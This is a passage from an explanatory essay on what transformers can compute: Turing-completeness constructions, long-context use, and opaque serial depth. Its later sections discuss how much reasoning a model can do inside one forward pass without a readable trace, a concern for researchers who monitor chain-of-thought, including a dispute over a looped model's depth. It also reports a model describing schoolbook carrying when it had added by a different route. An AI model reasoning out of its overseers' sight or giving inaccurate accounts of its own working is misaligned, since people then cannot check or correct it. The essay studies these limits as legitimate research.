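The lookup is the hard part. Attention computes averages, not sums, so the five moves come out as 3/5, and after fifty moves ending on the same square they would come out as 3/50. Merrill and Sabharwal pair this average with a second one, 1/5 or 1/50, and scale the pair to unit length. The result depends only on the 3. Two squares *q* and *k* match to the degree

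$$\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

which equals 1 only if *q* = *k*. Squares 3 and 4 score about 0.997. Squares 1,000 and 1,001 score about $1 - 5\times10^{-13}$, which a 32-bit number rounds to 1, so the network would confuse them.

For this reason the proof lets the number of bits of precision grow in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of tokens, while the network's depth stays fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal assume "saturated" attention, in which a head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. They also assume a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, a small change to the usual normalisation, and a number of steps at most polynomial in the length of the input.

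Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use components much closer to those of working models, with ordinary softmax attention and heavily rounded numbers. Their network holds the address of a square in binary, one coordinate per bit. It needs more layers because it finds the latest write to that square by a binary search that runs through successive layers. Its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time it must allow for, so squaring the permitted time doubles the number of layers. The written log is the same as before, except that the model also writes out the head's position in binary from time to time.

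Both constructions therefore still need extra resources to handle Turing's long labels. A tape with more squares needs longer addresses, and the network needs either more precise numbers or more layers to compare them.

Brösamle and Eckstein's network also keeps its internal values at −1, 0 or 1, which an ordinary network does not. After each attention layer, a small sub-network rounds any value within a quarter of one of these numbers to exactly that number, so small errors never accumulate. The network thus sorts its values into kinds, as the clerk does with blots of ink. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format would suffice for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

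### What it costs never to erase

A log grows with the length of the calculation, even if the tape stays tiny. Imagine a binary counter of twenty digits that runs from zero to its maximum, 1,048,575. It needs twenty squares. The last digit changes at every count, the one before it at every second count, the next at every fourth, and so on. An *m*-digit counter makes

$$2^{m+1} - m - 2$$

changes in all, which for twenty digits is 2,097,130. Each change needs a token, and so do the steps that only bring the head back to the last digit. The log would be more than twice as long as a one-million-token window, although twenty digits are all that the calculation needs to remember at any moment. A twenty-first digit would double it again. An actual model would more likely write out each new number than each change of a digit, but there are over a million numbers too.

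Yang and colleagues make the same complaint about harder problems, where the number of steps grows exponentially with problem size but the space needed grows slowly. All the remedies allow some of the text to be removed.

### Erasing, summarising and forgetting

Yang and colleagues' method, PENCIL, gives the model three special markers: one to open a subproblem, one to separate the working from its result, and one to close the subproblem. When the model writes the closing marker, a program deletes the working and the markers, leaving the earlier text followed by the result. Subproblems can be nested, like function calls. In a search for a solution, the model can set a variable to true, follow the consequences for pages, and keep only a single line recording that this branch fails. Because that line now follows different text, the program recomputes its cached vectors, and none of the deleted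 working remains in the cache.

For quantified logical formulas with ten variables, PENCIL cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. Yang and colleagues also tested it on Einstein's puzzle, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of five houses and who owns the fish. There it cut the longest context from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. A model with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of the test puzzles with PENCIL and 25% with an ordinary chain of thought.

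This comparison mainly shows what happens when the working doesn't fit in the window, since the researchers cut off any text that was longer. They also trained both models to imitate the traces, including the markers, of a solving program they had written, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model could work out for itself what is safe to delete.

In theory, PENCIL lets a fixed network simulate a Turing machine that takes *t* steps on *s* squares by writing a number of tokens proportional to *t*, in a context proportional to *s*. Yang and colleagues have the model summarise its log whenever the text is twice as long as the summary would be. If it summarised after every step, it would use nearly all its tokens on summaries, and if it summarised rarely, it would fill its context. The counter needs a summary of about twenty tokens, so the model would work until the text reached forty tokens,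 write a twenty-token summary, and delete the old forty. It would write about four million tokens instead of two million, but never hold many more than sixty at a time. The proof assumes hard attention (another name for saturated attention), a particular activation function, the position number as a direct input, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the space.

In a simpler scheme, the summarised chain of thought, the model ends each stretch of working with a summary, and the program starts a new context that holds only that summary. The new context omits even the question, so the summary must include whatever part of it still matters. In Brösamle and Eckstein's version, the summary gives the contents of the tape, the state and the position of the head, as Turing's state formula did. Their network again grows logarithmically, but with the permitted space instead of the permitted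 time.

They tested chain of thought with and without summaries on very hard Sudoku puzzles, using small models that they trained to imitate a standard search program. A six-layer model learned the procedure with summaries. Without them, the same model did badly on long traces, even at lengths it had seen in training. Adding two layers fixed this, whereas switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Their theory, unlike the earlier log-precision theory, suggests this result, though the evidence comes from one task and a few small models. A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles whose traces had at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set. Each of those took between one and nine million tokens of working.

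*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes a model whose window drops the oldest token each time the model writes a new one, with no need for markers or summaries. The window then works as a queue, and a machine with a queue, called a Post machine, can compute whatever a Turing machine can. The queue holds the tape as a loop. At each step the network reads the oldest token, applies a rule, and writes either a copy of the symbol or its replacement at the other end. After one full turn of the loop, the whole tape has passed through the network and the old version has left the window.

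Li and Wang's theorem is an exact equivalence. For inputs of length *n* and any non-decreasing bound $s(n) \ge n$,

$$\text{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \text{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer of fixed size can solve with a window proportional to $s(n)$, and the right side is the set that some Turing machine can solve with a tape proportional to $s(n)$. The right side contains the left because a Turing machine can keep the latest $s(n)$ tokens on its tape and compute each new one from them. The queue construction proves the reverse containment. It uses fixed precision and depth, but it assumes hard attention and a position code that an explicit formula adjusts to the window length.

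The construction is slow because a single step may require a full pass around the tape, so the number of tokens can grow as *t* times *s*. For the twenty-digit counter, that is roughly 40 million tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reduces the number of tokens by using several queues of different lengths. Zhou and Lu (2026) state in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that each simulated step then takes about $s^{1/k}$ tokens, where a larger *k* requires more attention heads or layers. With a million squares and *k* = 3, that would be on the order of a hundred tokens per step instead of a million.

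The equivalence also depends on what counts as the window. Li and Wang require each new token to depend only on the last *s* tokens. Zhou and Lu instead keep cached vectors that hold information that is not in the visible tokens. Their network runs the same layers *L* times per token and caches the result of every round. This divides both the window and the length of the trace by *L*, but part of the tape is then in the cache. They assume the cache starts with the right contents and don't count the work of putting them there.

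The table compares what the constructions assume. *t* is the number of steps the machine takes, and *s* is the number of squares it uses. Growth rates are given up to a constant factor, and token counts exclude the input.

| Construction | Attention | Precision | Depth | Tokens written | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | grows as log *t* | fixed | *t* | *t* |
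| Yang and colleagues | hard | grows as log *s* | fixed | *t* | *s* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, plain | softmax | grows as log log *t* | grows as log *t* | *t* | *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summarised | softmax | grows as log log *s* | grows as log *s* | *t* | *s* |
| Li and Wang | hard | fixed | fixed | *t* × *s* | *s* |

### What "Turing complete" says of a deployed model

Every row of the table assumes that something about the model can grow, whereas a deployed model has fixed weights, precision and context window. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that much of the literature blurs this difference. Most of the proofs provide a family of transformers, with bigger or more precise ones for longer inputs, but Turing completeness in the ordinary sense requires one fixed system that handles inputs of every length.

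Turing's clerk is a fixed system because only his supply of paper grows. If a proof uses a deeper or more precise network for longer calculations, that is like replacing the clerk with a more capable one each time the calculation gets longer.

Cui and colleagues count a growing window as a change of model too. That seems too strict for Li and Wang's construction, in which the rules stay the same and each step reads only the oldest and newest tokens. Apart from the adjusted position code, the longer window only adds storage. Their objection still holds for deployed models, whose windows have a maximum length.

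Once a text outgrows the window, a program must select the text the model reads next, and Cui and colleagues show that the selection method determines what the whole system can compute. One common method replaces older text with a summary, as in the compacting commands of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In their formal version of this method, everything the system retains must fit in a fixed-size window, so it has only constant space, however long it runs. Another method slides the window along the text and adds each new token at the far end. The text outside the window then serves as a queue as long as the input, which gives the system space proportional to the input. The system can be Turing complete if the program can store and retrieve text freely, and it is Turing complete regardless of what the transformer does if the program can run Python code.

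Qiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a limited window. They prove that a fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on all inputs, even if it can attend to an input of any length and write a chain of thought of any length. The sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but as the sums get longer, rounding makes the position codes repeat and turns small attention weights into zeros, so the network can't distinguish them all. Unlimited precision does not help if the correct token must outscore the next-best token by a fixed margin, because the influence of a single digit eventually shrinks below that margin. This is consistent with Li and Wang's result, because their hard attention can single out one token however long the text is.

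Qiao and colleagues then prove that an agent can simulate any Turing machine. Their agent consists of finite-precision transformers that decide and act, a separate memory, and simple tools. The result is correct but not very surprising, because a Turing machine is itself a small table of rules attached to an unlimited tape. Anything that can apply such a table reliably becomes Turing complete when given the tape. The result describes the whole system, and the model's part in it could be quite small.

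These theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their construction doesn't show that a transformer can learn to use its steps well, and Brösamle and Eckstein give a similar warning about theirs. A model with a finite context window isn't strictly Turing complete, but the same is true of a laptop with finite memory, and people rarely consider that a problem. For a model with a million-token window, it is more useful to know how well the model uses those tokens than whether it is Turing complete.

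### How well models use a long context

The clerk can return to an old square and reread it in light of what he has learned since. A transformer looks back at an earlier token with a new query, but the keys and values it reads were computed when it first processed that token. If later text changes what matters in earlier text, the stored vectors for the earlier text do not reflect the change.

Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, show how much more memory a reader can need, in the worst case, when a clue comes late. One example is a long list of instructions for moving between four rooms, such as "from room 1 go to room 3, from room 2 stay where you are". A reader who knows the starting room needs to remember only the current room, which takes two bits. A reader who learns the starting room at the end must remember where each of the four starts would have led, which has $4^4 = 256$ possibilities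 and takes eight bits. With *m* rooms the two figures are $\log_2 m$ and $m \log_2 m$, so with 1,024 rooms they are 10 bits and 10,240. The argument applies to a reader who sees the list once and can't look back. But transformers keep a record of every token, and Zou and Tang use the result only as a reason to expect that order matters.

To test this, they ran each of three models five times on every problem. In a second round, they gave each model its five traces for a problem along with the original text and question. In one condition the traces came after the long text. In the other they came before it, so the model could use its earlier findings as it processed the text. The words were the same in both conditions, and the question always came last.

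The problems came from three benchmarks. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between nodes and must either find the nodes that point to a given node ("parents") or give the result of a breadth-first search. In MRCR, it must find the right one of eight similar exchanges in a text of about 256,000 or 512,000 tokens. In the third, it answers questions about a recent novel of 400,000 to 700,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly correct or, for the novel, that a judging model accepted.

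| Model | Traces | Parents | Search | MRCR 256K | MRCR 512K | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | none | 29.2 | 31.6 | 53.8 | 45.4 | 60 |
| | after text | 43.0 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 49.4 | 71 |
| | before text | 81.8 | 58.8 | 76.2 | 52.6 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | none | 60.8 | 60.0 | 79.8 | 36.2 | 37 |
| | after text | 71.0 | 60.4 | 84.0 | 40.4 | 49 |
| | before text | 96.4 | 63.8 | 88.4 | 46.8 | 51 |
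| GLM-5.2 | none | 66.4 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43 |
| | after text | 83.2 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 65 |
| | before text | 100.0 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 55.4 | 66 |

All three models accept inputs of about a million tokens, but the first-pass scores show that they are far from using such inputs well. Finding the parents of a node requires only a careful search of the list, not long reasoning. Qwen's MRCR score falls by more than half from the shorter texts to the longer ones. Some of the failures may not be reading errors, since Zou and Tang also counted blocked and overlong answers as wrong.

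Traces placed before the text did better than the same traces placed after it in 26 of 27 comparisons, including some secondary measures not shown in the table. The gains were large on the parents task but just one or two points on the novel, where there were only twenty questions.

Further tests with DeepSeek's model on the parents task help to explain the effect. Putting a copy of the question before the list, without any traces, raised the score from 29.2% to 53.0%, and repeating the whole input raised it to 50.0%. Traces from unrelated problems lowered the score to 14.2%, so putting just any reasoning at the start doesn't help. When Zou and Tang removed the list and left only the traces and the question, the model scored 43.8%, about the same as the 43.0% it scored with the list before the traces. Given the traces, the list improved the score only when the model processed it after them.

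## Whether generating one token is an atomic step

Turing divided the clerk's work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. A language model also writes one symbol at a time, but the forward pass that produces each symbol is easy to divide into layers, and the layers into billions of multiplications and additions. On a plain reading of Turing's description, then, generating a token is not an atomic step.

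### Every step divides somewhere

One could object that this holds for any calculator, including the clerk. When he recognises a 1, millions of nerve cells respond to the light on his retina. A programmer sees a processor's add instruction as a single step, although the processor's circuits work out a carry for every bit. Turing's analysis leaves out the nerve cells because the steps of the sum are at the level of marks and rules. By the same reasoning, an analysis of a language model could start with tokens and treat the forward pass as an elementary step, much as Levy and colleagues do with their person at the whiteboard.

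The objection can go further. A model with a limited context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so one could in principle list them all in a table, with the most probable next token beside each. Generating a token would then mean looking up a row, which is all the clerk does when he applies a rule.

But the same kind of table would turn any calculation on inputs of limited size into a single step, even a year of the clerk's work, so it doesn't show that generating a token is atomic. It also breaks the limits Turing set, because the clerk has to recognise at a glance which row applies, and nobody can do that with a thousand tokens.

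A better test is whether the step contains intermediate results that could have been written down. When the clerk sees a 1, his nerve cells produce nothing he could have written as part of the sum. But if he looks at 1011, adds one in his head and writes 1100, the step is composite, however quickly he does it, because he has gone through 1010 and 1000. He could have written both in the notation he was already using, and anyone checking his work would have to reconstruct them.

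"Could have been written down" needs a restriction, because any vector can be described in words by listing its numbers. The result should be something people would write while working out the problem, such as a digit or a place name, and the rest of the pass should use it. Only experiments can show whether a forward pass contains such results, but the architecture limits how long a chain of them could be.

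### Counting the operations in a pass

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a measure of that limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate result. The paper uses circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory, instead of counting layers, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as a layer.

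A circuit in this sense is a network of gates joined by wires that each carry one number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication, or taking the larger. The other applies a function made of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces to a single number. Each gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, so gates that don't depend on each other work at the same time. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

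Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because four pairs become four sums, then two, then one. In general, *n* numbers take $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up.

The same function can have many circuits, so the depth of a network $f_\theta$ with *S* parameters is that of its shallowest circuit:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{Length}(P)$$

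*P* is a path through the circuit *C*, which can be any circuit that computes $f_\theta$ with a number of gates at most polynomial in *S*. Without this size limit, *C* could be the giant table, since a circuit with about $2^n$ gates can look up the value of any function of *n* inputs in about *n* rounds.

The next step is to mark which nodes of the circuit are readable, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. A path stops when it reaches a readable node, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch between readable nodes. Generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes in a row, but the opaque serial depth is only that of the deepest single pass.

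Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Layer | Multiply by the weights | Add up the products | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

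The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 multiplications, additions and ReLUs altogether, but most of them run in parallel.

Nine is a very loose upper bound on this network's depth. The network has a single input, and a graph of its output against that input would consist of straight lines. The definition allows such a function as one gate, so the network's true depth is 1. This reduction doesn't work for networks with many inputs, and finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the depth of the circuit that a network's own operations form, which is an upper bound on the true depth.

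They did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published:

| Model | Layers | Longest context (tokens) | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 131,072 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 131,072 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 131,072 | 11,662 |

For the largest model, the bound on a text of *T* tokens is

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

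This gives 11,522 operations at 1,024 tokens and 11,662 at 131,072 tokens. Making the text 128 times as long therefore adds 140 operations to the chain, or about 1.2%. The increase comes from the ten of the 62 layers that attend to the entire text. Each of these sums over all the tokens twice, once to normalise the attention weights and once to combine the values, and each sum takes $\log_2 T$ rounds. The other 52 layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so their depth stops growing beyond that length.

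These figures are only upper bounds on what a model could do, not measurements of what it does. The calculation uses only the architecture, so a Gemma model with random weights, which cannot answer anything, would get the same bound as the trained one. A chain of 11,662 operations is also not the same as 11,662 steps of reasoning. Each layer contributes nearly 190 of the operations, which mostly add up long lists of products and rescale vectors, and few of the partial sums would mean anything if written down.

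### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tighten the definition at its vaguest point, the choice of readable nodes. They wrote it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call their version NLS depth. A node counts as a readable break in the chain only under these conditions:

- Its outputs started out as imitations of text or other material that people can understand.
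- Developers have not since added outputs of another kind, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- They have not altered the model so that it treats the outputs as a different type of data.
- Training has not adjusted the outputs as if they were continuous quantities, by passing error signals back through them from later passes.

The two definitions disagree, for example, about models that feed a weighted mixture of several tokens' vectors into the next pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call the mixture readable because it is built from ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues would not, so under their definition the depths of successive passes add up. The same happens with latent reasoning and with some diffusion models.

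"Stricter" is only partly accurate. The conditions concern where the tokens came from, so a trace that has drifted into private jargon during reinforcement learning still satisfies them. NLS depth therefore cannot show whether a person can follow the trace. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want developers to be able to calculate a planned model's depth before training it.

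Their gates are also more powerful, since one gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For example, it can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and apply a ReLU. Gemma's activations are 16-bit numbers, so two fit on one wire. These differences lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same.

Other ways of counting differ even more. *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), an essay for general readers, treats each layer as one step and credits current models with about 100. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Fabien Roger that a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, involves about 400 serial operations. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens:

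$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a context of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 8,100 steps, or twenty times Roger's figure. So the objection about levels was partly right, because a forward pass has no single correct number of steps. Comparisons between models are more informative, as long as the steps are counted the same way for both. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who keep their architectures secret report their models' depth as a multiple of a known model's.

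### How depth has grown

By this measure, depth has grown slowly. Among open models with readable traces, Sheffield and colleagues found none deeper than 17,000 operations, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Growth has been slow partly because developers have expanded their models in several ways besides adding layers. Under the formula, doubling the number of layers doubles the total, but doubling the width of a model's vectors adds only four operations per layer.

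Across open models, depth has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with a standard rule that active parameters should grow as the square root of training computation, so depth would grow as the eighth root of training computation. If training computation increases fivefold each year, as it has for leading models, depth grows by a factor of $5^{1/8}$, or about 1.22, per year and doubles every three to four years. This estimate extrapolates from open models, and a change of architecture could quickly make it obsolete.

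The larger DeepSeek-V4 model is an exception that reveals a flaw in the measure. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of sixteen numbers. Each run adds about 100 operations to the chain, for a total of about 12,200. The measure counts these operations even though the procedure has no learned parameters and, Sheffield and colleagues conclude, could not support any hidden reasoning worth worrying about. Kimi K3 is a less clear case, because its extra depth comes from layers that maintain a running memory of the text, which Sheffield and colleagues do find somewhat concerning.

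Depth became a public dispute in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Information* reported that Astra used a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same block of layers more than once before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, describes the alarm this caused among researchers who rely on reading traces. Kahn's claim that such a model's only readable output is its final answer is misleading, because a looped transformer can repeat layers within each pass and still write out a trace one token at a time, with more computation behind each token.

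*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply on X from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saying that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is far shallower than a model that passes vectors from token to token for thousands of steps. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth or said how Pachocki measured it. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. At the growth rate they estimate for open models, depth would take more than three years to double.

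Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors, pointed out that the statement is also consistent with a setting that OpenAI could simply turn up. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires training one with more layers, but a looped one might need only more repetitions. Whether that would help depends on the model. Huginn, a looped research model, was trained with 32 repetitions on average and also worked with 64. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs one block of 28 layers only twice, according to kv.by's Russian-language report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*. The repetition itself doesn't affect whether generating a token is an atomic step, since 32 layers run twice form as long a chain as 64 layers run once.

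Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubted that limits of this size provide much reassurance. The circuit complexity specialists he had consulted agreed that a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much, and he called one in the hundreds a "fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes this to mean hundreds of layers. If he is right, a forward pass could do a good deal of hidden reasoning even without loops, and the practical question is how much trained models actually do.

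### What models work out before writing anything

Questions that require an unstated intermediate fact give the clearest evidence. To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic, when it completes this sentence with "Austin" straight away. They replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret, and found a group that represents Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer. When they suppressed the Texas components and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

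So the pass contained an intermediate result that later layers used and that the model could have written as a single word. By the test proposed above, generating "Austin" was a composite step. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was partly recalling a familiar association. Their method satisfactorily explains only a minority of the questions they have tried it on, and it describes the substitute components, which only approximate the network.

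Right answers alone are weaker evidence than tracing, because a model may have seen both ends of a chain together in its training data. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning…*, Greenblatt (2026) tried to make this unlikely. One of his questions was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to mention the two facts together. The models had to answer immediately.

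Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. Every model scored at about chance on four-step questions. Without filler tokens after the question, Gemini's scores dropped to 46% and 18%.

Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so a correct answer to a three-step question suggests that the model found two intermediate results without writing them down, unless it guessed or found a shortcut. Three steps are few compared with the thousands of operations in the depth bounds, yet the best model Greenblatt tested failed on most of the three-step questions. Looking up a fact may take many layers, and the layers that store the second fact have to come after the ones that find the first. But models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and newer ones may have gone further. Depth could be part of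 the reason. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports an estimate that having 1.3 times as many layers is associated with a doubling in the length of task a model can complete without a trace, measured by how long the task takes a human. The post warns that the experiments on open models had several confounding factors and that extra loops may help less than extra layers.

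Addition is a more awkward case because the model does not take the clerk's steps, either in writing or internally. To add 36 and 59, a person who learned addition at school adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and adds it to the tens. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same sum, they found two routes working in parallel in the network. One estimates the size of the sum as something near 92. The other uses only the last digits and finds, much as if it used a memorised table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

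When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so it had not used the explanation to reach the answer. It had presumably learned from human writing how people explain addition, but had learned to add by a different method when it was trained on sums.

A person could write "ends in 5" as a step and, with some tolerance, "about 92" too, so the pass is again composite. But slowing the pass down and looking between the layers could not recover the clerk's working, because the traced routes never produced a separate carried 1. The model uses a different method from a clerk who does the sum in his head and leaves his steps unwritten, and its method suits a device that can do many things at once.

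### Gandy's machine instead of the clerk

Gandy's account of machines, unlike Turing's account of a clerk, allows any number of parts to change at once. His four principles fit one layer of a transformer fairly well. The vectors at all positions form the state, and the layer turns that state into the next one. The parts are numbers of fixed precision, so they have a bounded size and come in a bounded number of types, and they are nested only shallowly.

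Attention violates the fourth principle, that each part of the new state may depend only on a bounded part of the old one. A cell in the Game of Life has eight neighbours however large the grid is, but the number of positions that a position in a transformer can attend to grows with the length of the text.

A context window of a million tokens is a bound, so it satisfies the principle's wording. But accepting that bound would make the principle empty, because any device with finite memory would then count as local. The 52 layers of Gemma 3 27B that attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens fit the principle better, because they would still read only 1,024 tokens if the window grew. The other ten layers read the whole text and have no such limit.

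It works better to use a shorter step, such as a single gate in the circuits of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Each gate reads at most two numbers, so it depends on a bounded part of the state even when the whole layer does not. Attention to 131,072 tokens then takes many steps, including 17 rounds to add the weights and another 17 to combine the values. On this reading, opaque serial depth counts the steps that a parallel machine of roughly Gandy's kind takes between one token and the next.

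As a text gets longer, the hardware needs more parts, which fill more space and need longer wires between them. If the text can grow without limit, a signal from its far end eventually takes more time than $\log_2 T$ rounds allow. For the context windows of present models, the longer wires slow the hardware but don't change which operations depend on which.

The clerk is still a good comparison for what happens between passes. A Gandy machine carries its whole state into the next step, whereas the model's top-layer result affects later passes only through the token the program picks. The model is therefore closest to a parallel machine that runs for a limited number of rounds, writes one symbol on the clerk's paper, and starts again. With Gemma 3 27B, a reader of the trace sees one new token for every chain of up to 11,662 operations.

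## Which problems need steps taken one after another

A forward pass performs at most some thousands of operations in a row, and a longer question barely raises that number. This limit doesn't matter when the work can be done in parallel, as when hardware adds a long list of numbers in pairs. Other problems seem to need more sequential steps as the question gets longer, and for those a model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, defines this difference precisely.

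### The limit on a single pass

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results on transformers as circuits. They use a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*, whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates can take any number of inputs, whereas the gates used to define opaque serial depth take at most two. The number of gates can grow as a polynomial in *n*, but the depth must be the same for every *n*. TC0 is the class of problems these circuits can solve, and AC0 is the smaller class they can solve without majority gates.

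A transformer without a trace fits this description because its number of layers does not depend on the question. The proofs build a small circuit of constant depth for each operation in a layer, then connect these circuits. Attention is the hard operation because it averages over up to *n* positions, which requires counting, and the majority gates make that possible. Since the number of layers and the depth of each layer are fixed, the whole circuit has fixed depth.

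The result depends on how many bits the network uses for each number. Researchers usually assume that the number of bits grows as the logarithm of the text's length *n*, which is just enough to give each position its own number (20 bits for a million tokens). One pass then stays within TC0. If the number of bits is constant, the network cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, and one pass stays within AC0.

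Hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Earlier proofs ignored this, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) also account for it in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They prove that the TC0 bound still holds for fixed-point numbers with logarithmic precision, but leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers rounded in this way.

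### What written steps add

With logarithmic precision, the results for different lengths of trace are as follows.

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log *n* | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to *n* | all regular languages, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

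Li and colleagues explain why a trace of logarithmic length adds nothing. If each token of the trace is a 0 or a 1, a trace of 20 tokens has about a million possible versions. A circuit can check all of them at once, find the one the model would have written, and read off the answer. For an input of a million tokens, a circuit of reasonable size can have a million parallel branches. But a trace of a thousand tokens has $2^{1000}$ versions, too many for any such circuit to check.

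A regular language is a set of strings that a device with finitely many states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. The strings with an even number of 1s are an example. A model can recognise any regular language by writing down the device's state after each symbol, so the trace is about as long as the input. Merrill and Sabharwal derive this from their simulation of a Turing machine, which also shows that a trace of polynomial length is enough for every problem solvable in polynomial time. They derive the upper limits in the last two rows of the table by bounding the time a Turing machine needs to simulate the transformer. Li and colleagues get a similar result from circuits. Their model imitates a circuit of *T* gates one gate per token, looking up each gate's inputs among the earlier tokens and then writing the gate's value. Writing a value returns it to the bottom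 layer, so the network's full depth is available again for the next gate.

How certain this is also depends on precision. With a constant number of bits, written steps provably help, without any assumptions, because parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) lies outside AC0 and a linear trace computes it. With logarithmic precision, the gain rests on conjecture, because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Li and colleagues show that a network can solve every problem in TC0 in one pass if its vectors may be polynomially wide. If the two classes turned out to be equal, which hardly anyone expects, such wide networks would in principle gain nothing from a polynomial trace.

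### A thousand swaps of five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone gives a model a list of 1,000 swaps and asks for the final order. The model can write the order after each swap. If the first swap exchanges positions 1 and 2 and the next exchanges positions 2 and 3, the trace begins ABCDE, BACDE, BCADE. The model needs only the previous order and the next swap to work out each new order, and the order after the 1,000th swap is the answer.

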